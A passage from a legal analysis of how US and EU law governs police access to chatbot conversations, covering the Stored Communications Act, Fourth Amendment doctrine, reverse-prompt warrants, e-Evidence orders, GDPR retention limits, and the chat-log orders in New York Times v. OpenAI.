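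Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adapted from her March 2026 lecture, compares using a chatbot to visiting a website. She writes that for more than 20 years courts have readily treated what passes between a browser and a server as electronic communications, and that they have treated search queries as contents. She concludes that the Act protects both prompts and the chatbot's replies.

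The comparison shows that a prompt can be a communication, but not that the company receiving it is a provider under the Act. In a 2005 case about JetBlue, which had given passenger records to a defence contractor, a federal court in New York held that selling tickets through a website did not make the airline either kind of provider. OpenAI is arguably different, because JetBlue used computers to sell flights, whereas a chatbot user is buying the computing itself. This seems the better reading, at least for a chatbot that summarises documents or writes code. It fits less well for a companion chatbot that presents itself as the person the user is talking to.

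Pfefferkorn also finds signs that the federal government agrees with her. When Homeland Security investigators sought a warrant for ChatGPT records, their affidavit cited the Act's provisions on compelled disclosure. She concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant without consulting anyone in Washington. The affidavit is weak evidence of a considered government position, and it would not bind a court.

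A second objection is that the Act bars a remote computing service from disclosing contents only if it holds them "solely" to provide storage or processing and is not authorised to access them for other services. The Congressional Research Service thought a provider allowed to use contents for advertising, for example, might fall outside the ban. Chatbot companies often use conversations to train future models, which could have the same effect.

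In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal went further, holding that the Act did not restrict the companies behind Snapchat and Facebook because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. Lawyers for a man accused of murdering his brother had sought the brother's messages on both services, and the companies had refused, citing the Act.

Pell and Salgado object that this would remove protection from almost every commercial service, including an email provider that scans attachments for malware. In their view, security checks and improvements are part of the service, and analysing contents to show advertisements is another form of processing. They are right that Congress expected businesses to run these services for profit. But their argument is stronger for safety scans than for training, because training a new model on someone's conversation is harder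 to describe as processing it for that customer. The digital rights group EFF urged the California Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Federal courts can read the federal statute differently, whatever that court decides.

In 2026, a panel of privacy specialists described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reasonably judged that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated.

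### If the Act does not apply

If a court held that chatbots fall outside the Act, no general federal ban would stop an AI company from giving conversations to the police. A user could still sue the company for breach of contract if it broke its promises, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, could act against a company that deceived users about how it shares their data. State privacy laws and federal rules for particular sectors, such as health care, might also apply. But a company that had clearly reserved the right to report any conversation would face little risk under contract or consumer law.

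Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations would barely matter for a credible murder threat, since the emergency exception already permits the report. It matters more for reports about tax evasion or drug use, and for disclosures to anyone other than the police. Even then, the Act's ban would do little to protect users if a court found consent as readily as the one in Rosenow's case did.

AI companies have reason to want the Act to apply, because its ban on disclosure gives them a ground for refusing when a divorcing spouse or a business rival demands someone's chats. Pell and Salgado warn that without the ban, any litigant could seek private messages from the provider, including those of people not involved in the case.

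### When a company's scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but only by the government. Under the private search doctrine, police may look at what a private party has already found and handed over, as long as they don't search significantly further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), freight company employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look at what the employees had uncovered.

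Under the doctrine, whether police need a warrant to read a chatbot conversation that a company sends them can depend on how much of it the company's staff read. If a reviewer reads ten messages and the company sends the police two hundred, opening the other 190 could be a new search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known child abuse images, but no Google employee had looked at those files. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have allowed officers to open such files because a match to a known image is almost certain to be right. A classifier's finding that a conversation is threatening is not nearly as certain, so the government would have a weaker argument for reading the conversation without a warrant if no employee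 had read it.

A private company's search also counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. Ninth Circuit courts ask whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the search, and whether the company intended to help the police or to serve its own purposes. Rosenow relied on this doctrine to try to exclude the evidence from his criminal trial.

The companies had worked closely with the authorities. Yahoo began investigating in 2014 after the money-transfer company Xoom told it about suspicious accounts in the Philippines. Stamos (2026), who took part in the investigation, says in the lecture *Working with Law Enforcement* that Yahoo sent its findings to the national clearinghouse and met FBI and Homeland Security agents to stress their importance. The wider investigation identified more than 1,000 people and led to at least 100 arrests. Rosenow also alleged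 that Facebook searched accounts when the government sent it legal process that mentioned child exploitation.

The Ninth Circuit still upheld his conviction in 2022. According to Hayes, the court found that the companies had "legitimate business reasons" for removing child exploitation from their platforms and had investigated Rosenow for those reasons. The court also distinguished the duty to report known child abuse material from a duty to search for it, which federal law does not impose.

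On that reasoning, OpenAI's and Anthropic's routine scans are private searches. Both companies have business reasons to keep violent users off their products, and sending the results to the police does not make them government agents. That could change if an FBI agent asked OpenAI to read a particular person's chats because the bureau had no warrant. The company would then be searching on the government's behalf, much as the woman in *M.M. v. Netherlands* recorded her calls at the suggestion of the Dutch police.

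A law requiring companies to scan chats would have the same effect on a much larger scale. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules under which private railways tested workers for drugs and alcohol. It treated the compulsory tests as government searches. It also applied the Fourth Amendment to tests that the rules merely authorised, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted the results. A company required to scan chats could hardly claim to be acting only for its own purposes.

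A government search can be lawful even without a warrant or individual suspicion. The Court upheld the railway tests, which required neither, citing public safety and the workers' reduced expectation of privacy in a heavily regulated industry. Chatbot users do not work in such an industry, and a compulsory scan would examine the private writing of millions of people whom nobody suspects. If a court found the scan unreasonable, a defendant could ask the judge to exclude the flagged conversation and any evidence police found through it. Compulsory scanning could therefore make some dangerous users harder to convict.

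## How do police get conversations that the company did not volunteer, and how may they use them?

Police can get a conversation that the company has not reported by reading it on the user's device or demanding it from the company. Searching the device is often easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers a phone's passcode and consent to search it, and the officers found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. If the phone is locked or missing, or the police don't know whose phone to look for, they have to demand the conversation from the company.

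### Subpoena, court order, warrant

The Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may volunteer, also sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure (18 U.S.C. § 2703). With a subpoena, which usually requires no judge's approval, investigators can get basic details such as the customer's name, IP addresses, session times and means of payment. For most other account records they need a court order, which a judge grants if they offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. A warrant requires a precise description of what the police want and probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

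The Act requires a warrant only for messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for material held by a remote computing service, the government can instead use a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer, and it can often delay that notice. Since a chatbot may well be a remote computing service, a prosecutor relying on the Act's text alone could demand a year of someone's chats without showing probable cause.

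In practice investigators seem to get warrants. OpenAI requires one before it gives American police the contents of a chat, except in emergencies. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous, because the company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The FBI still used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok. But a company can change its policy, so users have firmer protection only if the Constitution requires a warrant.

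### Emails, phone records and prompts

The main authority for requiring a warrant under the Constitution is *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Federal investigators had used a subpoena and a court order to get about 27,000 emails of a man who sold herbal supplements. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, as in letters or telephone calls. The government therefore needed a warrant, and the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to get the emails without one. The court still let the prosecution use the emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

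A prompt is also text that someone writes and leaves with a provider, so *Warshak* fits it well. But the court said that a provider's terms might defeat the expectation of privacy if the provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor its customers' messages. Chatbot companies announce something close to that when they tell users about safety checks, so a prosecutor could argue that a user who accepted those terms had no expectation of privacy.

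The government's broader argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people cannot reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend it to records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court reasoned that these records revealed far more about his life than bank records would have, and that he had not really shared them voluntarily, because carrying a phone is hardly optional.

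Chat histories can be at least as revealing as a list of the cell towers a phone has connected to, but it is harder to argue that users did not share them voluntarily, because a phone connects to towers automatically while a user has to type each prompt. Courts have disagreed about whether Google searches, which users also type, are private. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in such searches. Colorado's highest court had held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that users do have a privacy right in their searches, but it based that right on the state constitution.

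### How far *Chatrie* reaches

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026) weakens the argument that users give up their privacy by typing to a chatbot. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its records for phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union. The officers examined nine more closely, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

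Six of the nine justices agreed that the police conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they acquired his location data. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records even when a company holds the records and the police look at only two hours of them. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which can also reconsider whether the prosecution may use the evidence because the officers acted in good faith.

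The ruling is about location and does not mention chatbots, but parts of the reasoning apply to them. Kagan compared the location records to a personal journal, and to emails, documents and photographs that a user reasonably views as his own even though Google stores them. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to switch the location service on. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a phone involves a similar choice, including sending an email, and that they do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Those ordinary things now include asking a chatbot about private matters such as a rash.

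A prosecutor could still use the opinion to argue that chatbot users share their conversations with the company. Kagan reasoned that phone users do not really share their location data with Google, because they do not want an outsider to look at it or use it. A chatbot user does want the company's system to use what he types, since he would get no answer otherwise. The better reply is that he wants a machine to process his words and does not want an employee or a detective to read them. But the Court has not considered a service whose purpose is to respond to the text.

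Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, therefore advise defence lawyers to rely on *Warshak* to argue that the text is private and on *Chatrie* to argue that using a service is not a waiver. That seems right, and most judges will probably require a warrant for chat logs, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on prompts.

A warrant requirement would not keep many chats out of court. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud, who said the search would expose his defence strategy. The judge left him free to claim privilege over particular items later. The US Supreme Court also preserved the rule that police may search without a warrant when an emergency is urgent enough.

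*Chatrie* also does not protect a user whom the company reports on its own initiative, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies. The ruling matters when police then seek more of the user's data. If OpenAI sends the FBI ten messages about a planned killing, agents will normally need a warrant to get the rest of the account, and those ten messages may well supply the probable cause.

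### Sherlock Holmes meets Q

A reverse-prompt warrant orders the company to identify whoever typed a particular prompt, unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect. The first known federal example came from Homeland Security Investigations, which had been looking for the administrator of a group of child abuse sites on the dark web.

While chatting with an undercover agent on one of the sites, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, which had nothing to do with the crimes. He had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and another exchange had produced a humorous poem about the song *Y.M.C.A.* in the style of Donald Trump. In September 2025 investigators obtained a warrant that described the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date of 18 April, and ChatGPT's replies. Pfefferkorn (2025)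 reports in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI answered with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Some early coverage of the case was wrong or misleading. Brewster (2025) broke the story in *Forbes* that October, in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, which relayed his report, said that the department had not asked for identifying information because it believed it already knew who the man was. But in the court papers, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, the affidavit stated that investigators had only an online username, and the warrant demanded the user's names, account credentials, IP addresses and other identifying details for April 2025. Both accounts could be true at different times, because investigators had arrested a suspect by October.

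The headline of heise online's *Precedent* makes the opposite mistake by crediting ChatGPT data with identifying him. According to the article itself, investigators did not need the data in the end. The man had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that he was having medical examinations, and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Investigators used those details to trace him to a former job at Ramstein Air Force Base. The case proves that OpenAI can find an account from a prompt, but it is poor evidence that the police need this power.

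The warrant was narrow because it sought one person, whom the agent had good reason to suspect, and another user was very unlikely to have typed the same prompt and received the same long replies. Pfefferkorn contrasts it with an order for everyone who searched for the address of a house that later burned down, which might identify the arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A chatbot equivalent would be an order to name everyone who asked how to get a gun without a licence in the week before a shooting. Most of those people would have nothing to do with the shooting, and some would have asked because they feared for their own safety.

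Critics also object that any such order requires the company to search the records of all its users, though the police have grounds to suspect almost none of them. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held for this reason that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. A government lawyer can answer that when a computer looks for one exact sentence and returns one account, nobody learns anything about the other users. That answer is fair for the Sherlock Holmes prompt but much weaker for a search by topic. No federal court had issued a binding ruling on reverse-prompt warrants by May 2026, and *Chatrie* left open what would make the comparable geofence warrant valid.

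The company's safety system is in one respect more intrusive than this, because it checks everyone's conversations without a crime to investigate or a judge's permission. The Constitution treats the two searches differently only because a private company chooses to run the safety system.

Companies have some influence over how common these orders become. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' devices and could no longer comply with such warrants. OpenAI's policy requires that a demand "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which would give it a reason to refuse a search by topic. A judge could still order it to comply.

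### Orders from European judges

In Europe, police used to need help from the authorities of the country where a provider was based, which could take months. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let an authority in one member state use a European Production Order to demand data directly from a provider's establishment or representative in another. According to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), the order applies wherever the provider stores the data, and a provider that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

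The Regulation also sets stricter conditions for more sensitive data. For any offence, a prosecutor can order a provider to hand over data that only identify a user. For the contents of messages, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Some offences, including certain crimes involving terrorism or child abuse, qualify regardless of the sentence. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. When the police want contents, they must usually notify the authorities where the provider is established, who can object on limited grounds, including a manifest breach of fundamental rights.

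Whether a chatbot provider has to obey these orders is unsettled. The Regulation covers telephone and messaging companies and other online services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers services that store or process data for users, provided that storage is a defining component of the service. That condition is meant to exclude businesses that keep customers' data only incidentally, such as an accountant who works online. OpenAI could say that people come to ChatGPT for answers and that the saved history is an extra. A prosecutor could reply that ChatGPT keeps users' files, remembers past conversations and draws on them in its answers. The prosecutor has the better case against a product built around memory, and a chatbot that lets several people share a conversation would fall under the Regulation even more clearly. A service that deletes each chat when the window closes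 probably would not be covered.

If the Regulation does cover ChatGPT, many orders will go to Dublin, because an Irish company provides the service to users in the European Economic Area. OpenAI's policy, in effect since January, still directs foreign police to diplomatic or other official channels in most cases. The new system may start slowly. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant implementation gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states on the day the Regulation began to apply.

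American investigators can also reach a European user's chats through the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a US provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data are stored abroad. An American warrant served on OpenAI in San Francisco could therefore reach the chats of a man in Cologne if the American company can retrieve them. OpenAI might then have to choose between the warrant and the GDPR's restrictions on foreign demands. The Fourth Amendment would give the man little protection, because it generally does not cover foreigners abroad. He would have to rely on the Stored Communications Act and on OpenAI's rule that it releases the contents of chats only in response to a warrant.

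### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI has published how many government requests for user data it received in the second half of 2025 and how many it answered with data. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives only the number received.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Accounts disclosed, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
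|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (names, email addresses, payment data) | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content (prompts, replies, files) | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI are growing fast. It received 71 in the second half of 2024, and the total later rose from 309 in one half-year to 794 in the next. These numbers are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

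OpenAI said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement on its own initiative in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than the number of demands for contents it had received in the previous six months. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts. But if both continue at that rate, most of the conversations that OpenAI gives to the police outside child abuse cases will probably be disclosed without a judge's approval. OpenAI makes far more child abuse reports, and sent 126,597 to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026.

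Police asked OpenAI for data in an emergency ten times in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data once. In the other nine cases, it may have judged that nobody's life was in danger or had nothing to give. Its figures do not give reasons for refusals or separate requests by country, suspected crime or use of a reverse-prompt warrant. American law allows companies to report secret national security demands only in broad ranges, and OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for late 2025. No company's figures include searches of users' own phones.

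### Can words typed only to an AI be a threat?

Police can usually use a conversation as evidence of some other crime, but in the Lee County case the woman's messages to Claude are themselves the alleged crime. The charge was still pending in October 2026, and no court is known to have ruled on whether such messages can count as a threat.

Florida's law on written threats, section 836.10, is unusually broad. It covers anyone who sends, posts or transmits a threat to kill or injure another person "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". In 2016, under an earlier, narrower version, an appeals court overturned a finding against a teenager who had tweeted about shooting up a school, because he had not sent the tweets to the people he threatened. The legislature then widened the offence, so the person threatened no longer has to receive the threat.

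A prosecutor can argue that the statute, read literally, covers the woman's words. She transmitted them to Anthropic's servers, the company's policies allow staff to read flagged chats, and a reviewer did read them. Her lawyer can answer that legislators were thinking of social media posts, which people write for others to see, and that Florida courts must resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On the literal reading, a threat in a document saved to an online drive could also be a felony if the storage company's staff can open it. Few people would expect that, but the statute's wording does not clearly exclude it.

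The First Amendment gives her a stronger defence. It does not protect true threats, which the Supreme Court described in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as statements by which the speaker "means to communicate" a serious intent to commit violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court added that the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Someone who believes that only a machine will see her diary is unaware of that risk, so she is not consciously disregarding it. The case could therefore depend on what she knew about human review. A user who had received a warning from the company, or who wrote that he hoped the staff were reading, would find it harder to claim that he did not know.

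An older federal case also helps the defence. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), prosecutors charged a student at the University of Michigan over emails in which he and another man exchanged fantasies of sexual violence. The Sixth Circuit held that the emails were not threats because neither man had written them to intimidate anyone. Florida's courts do not have to follow that decision, and a judge there could point out that the law against threats exists partly to prevent violence, a purpose that applies whether or not the victim has heard the threat. Even so, a prosecution based only on words typed to an AI looks legally weak. The man in Palm Beach County had also sent messages directly to his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to written threats, among other charges, so no court had to decide whether his words to ChatGPT would have been enough.

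### A second decision before punishment

Cheon and colleagues recommend that the state separately control the use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Their model is a federal law on the records of patients in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, 42 U.S.C. § 290dd-2(c). Unless the patient consents or a court allows it, nobody may use the records as evidence against the patient, to investigate the patient or to apply for a warrant. In deciding whether to allow it, a judge must weigh the public interest against the harm to the patient and to treatment. Under the accompanying regulations, the judge can let prosecutors use the records against a patient only if the crime is extremely serious and other ways of getting the information would not work.

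A similar law for chatbots would let a company report a threat and let officers visit the user, warn the person in danger and take other steps to prevent violence. A prosecutor would need a judge's permission to use the conversation against its author. The judge would almost certainly have given permission in the Palm Beach County case, because the man was stalking a real woman. In Lee County, the judge would have to weigh a diary against an alleged mention of a new gun. If a referral about a knife also contained an admission of drug use, the prosecution could not use the admission.

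This last example is the best argument for the proposal. A company may break a user's confidence because someone's life is at risk, and that reason does not extend to drug charges. The proposal also addresses the worry that safety reports become a shortcut around the warrant requirement, but only if the law, like its model, also restricts warrants based on the report. Otherwise the police could use the referred messages to get a warrant for the account and receive the same messages again without restriction.

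Some of the objections are serious. Congress protects treatment records so that people with addictions will seek treatment, and society may not have the same interest in people confiding in ChatGPT. Courts normally exclude evidence because the police broke a rule, whereas officers who receive a referral have done nothing wrong. A victim might fairly ask why a jury should not see a written plan to kill her. Since companies are supposed to report only grave dangers, a judge might approve nearly every request, which would make the check a formality in most cases.

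The proposal also assumes that officials can separate preventing violence from punishing the person who planned it. In Florida the arrest did both, because a criminal charge let the police hold someone they feared would use a gun. A law could allow the arrest but require a judge's approval within a few days, before prosecutors file charges. If the judge refused, the police would have to release a person they still considered dangerous, unless a doctor found grounds for hospital care or the police had other evidence of a crime. They could ask a court to take away the person's guns under Florida's risk protection law, but the referred conversation might be their only evidence, so the new law would have to let them use it in that request.

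## How long may flagged conversations be kept?

A company can refer a conversation to the police, and detectives can seize it, only while the company still has a copy. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis adds that a stored conversation can also leave the user's control through lawsuits and data breaches. Early deletion protects the user against all of these.

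Deletion also destroys evidence of danger. The man in Palm Beach County wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend for about two months, and a reviewer who saw only one evening's messages might have taken them for an outburst. OpenAI explained in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a post for business customers, that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, and that people may coordinate misuse across accounts.

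### What the companies keep

The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* as of November 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of March 2026, with explanations that Google updated in May. The period for Anthropic's temporary ("incognito") chats comes from its rules for business products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
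|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as "reasonably necessary", or until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, or longer for "security or legal obligations" | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them; otherwise no period in the notice |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, unless flagged | 72 hours |
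| Flagged chats | No period given | Up to 2 years | No separate period |
| Risk scores | No period given | Up to 7 years | No period given |

Only Anthropic gives a retention period for flagged chats, which is two years. The period applies when an automated system marks a chat as breaking the rules, and Anthropic does not mention a shorter one for chats that a reviewer later finds harmless. A novelist's murder scene could therefore be kept for two years if the system flags it. Anthropic may keep chats longer if necessary to combat violations of its policy.

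OpenAI's page doesn't make clear how long the company keeps a banned user's ChatGPT conversations. Google's three-year retention period is less useful for finding dangerous people because the company disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside reviewers see them. But Google keeps some data longer for security and abuse prevention, without specifying a limit.

### Storage limitation and erasure

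The GDPR sets no fixed time limit. Its storage limitation rule (Article 5) lets a company keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires, and the company must be able to prove that it complies. Article 13 also requires the company to tell users the retention period or, if that isn't possible, the criteria for setting it. The criterion "security or legal obligations" gives users little idea of when a flagged conversation will be deleted.

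The Court of Justice applied the storage rule strictly in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022). A Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' data into a test database to fix a fault and then failed to delete the copy, which a hacker found about a year and a half later. The Court held that the company could keep the copy only as long as it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. If a chatbot company keeps a conversation only to find out whether someone is in danger, that purpose ends when a reviewer concludes that nobody is, and the company then needs another reason to keep it.

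Under Article 17, a user can demand erasure once the company no longer needs the data, or after successfully objecting to processing based on legitimate interests.

Two exceptions to the right to erasure matter here. A company may refuse to erase data if EU or national law obliges it to keep them, though an American court order does not count. It may also refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, and the text does not limit this to claims in Europe. A provider could keep the messages behind a ban in case the user sues over it, or in case a victim's family sues the provider for not reporting the threat. But anyone might sue over anything, so the exception would cover almost all data unless the claim had to be realistic. Users may also want the data kept. Under Article 18, someone who needs the messages for a legal claim, such as a man arrested over a misread joke, can ask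 the company to store them and do nothing else with them.

Keeping risk scores is harder to justify than keeping text. After Anthropic deletes a flagged chat at two years, it can keep the chat's score for another five, when neither a reviewer nor the user can check whether the score was right. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the EU Court of Justice held that the agency could not keep records of people's release from their debts for three years when the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. The release was meant to give debtors a fresh start, and the Court clearly gave weight to a person's interest in no longer being judged on an old record. The analogy is limited, because no law sets a comparable period for signs of dangerousness.

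Suppose the provider bans the man in Cologne who wrote that he had bought a hunting knife and that someone was going to pay, but does not report him. It could defend keeping the threat and the messages around it for some months, because he may act on the threat or come back to the service. Two years would be harder to defend and would require evidence, such as figures on how many banned users return and after how long. The provider should also have a person judge whether the threat looked real, restrict who can open the file, and set a date to review it.

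### The rulings on data retention laws

The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that make companies store data about everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled an EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. It objected that the directive covered people with no link, even an indirect one, to serious crime. *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) extended this reasoning to national laws. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law even though it required storage for only four or ten weeks. Governments may still order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, and may order targeted retention of data about people or places connected with serious crime.

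Those laws covered records about communications, not their content. A law that made chatbot companies store everyone's conversations for the police would intrude much further and would almost certainly fail in court. A government could not avoid this result by arguing that a chatbot is not a communications service, because in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court used the GDPR to apply similar limits to laws on companies that host online content.

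The rulings do not directly restrict what a company chooses to keep, because the Court was reviewing legislation, and no legislature told Anthropic to keep flagged chats for two years. The GDPR governs that choice, but judges interpret it in light of the same fundamental rights, so part of the Court's reasoning still applies. Keeping every user's chats for years in case one proves dangerous looks like the retention that the Court rejected. A company that keeps only flagged chats has a better argument if its flags are based on objective signs of danger. It may also keep ordinary chats because users like to have their history, but it needs a separate justification for searching them for old threats.

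### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The most important test of a promise to delete chats came from a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using news articles to build AI, and other publishers joined the suit. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, refused to make OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

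On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user's request or a privacy law required deletion. OpenAI had still not told her that it would preserve the data, and the newspapers suing it had given her reason to think that it was deleting a significant volume.

Deleting a chat now hid it without erasing it. When users found out in June, one complaint drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Writing for OpenAI, Lightcap (2025) explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the court order covered free and ordinary paid accounts but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement,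 because OpenAI had never stored their prompts.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still holds some data from April to September of that year, though it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Lightcap promised that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations. Under those terms, OpenAI could not search the data for dangerous users to report, because such reports are voluntary. A warrant does create a legal obligation, so police could probably still get a chat that an American deleted in the summer of 2025.

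The newspapers then sought older conversations and eventually won a sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample left out deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI removed identifying details but wanted to hand over only the chats that a search connected to the newspapers. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the newspapers and their expert had put the share with relevant output at between 0.001% and 0.006%, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats.

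Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and restricting use of the evidence by court order would fail to protect its users. She also reasoned that chats which did not reproduce an article could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*.

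District judge Sidney Stein upheld the production of the logs on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the logs' relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had cited a precedent about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein held that privacy interests were weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. The Supreme Court was less receptive to that kind of argument in *Chatrie* six months later, but that case concerned what counts as a government search and does not control what one company must give another in a civil suit.

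The courts recognised that users have a privacy interest and relied on safeguards to protect it. The newspapers' lawyers may search the sample but may not copy or print anything irrelevant to the case, according to an OpenAI post covered in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Removing names protects people less when they describe their own lives. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries under user numbers instead of names, and reporters at the *New York Times*, one of the newspapers in this case, identified a woman in Georgia from hers. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, stresses that the ChatGPT users had no stake in the case and no chance to defend their conversations.

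On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This brought the total to 108 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the additional conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered". The newspapers dispute that OpenAI had only just found them. They allege that it had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before they sued, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026).

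In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The accusation includes deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

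OpenAI angered users by keeping their chats and the newspapers by deleting some. A company facing both complaints may decide that it is safer to keep too much than to delete too much. Even if it sincerely promises to delete chats, a court can order it to keep them, and American police can have an account's data frozen while they seek a warrant. The 2025 court order could affect all customers except those whose conversations OpenAI did not have.

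### After a ban

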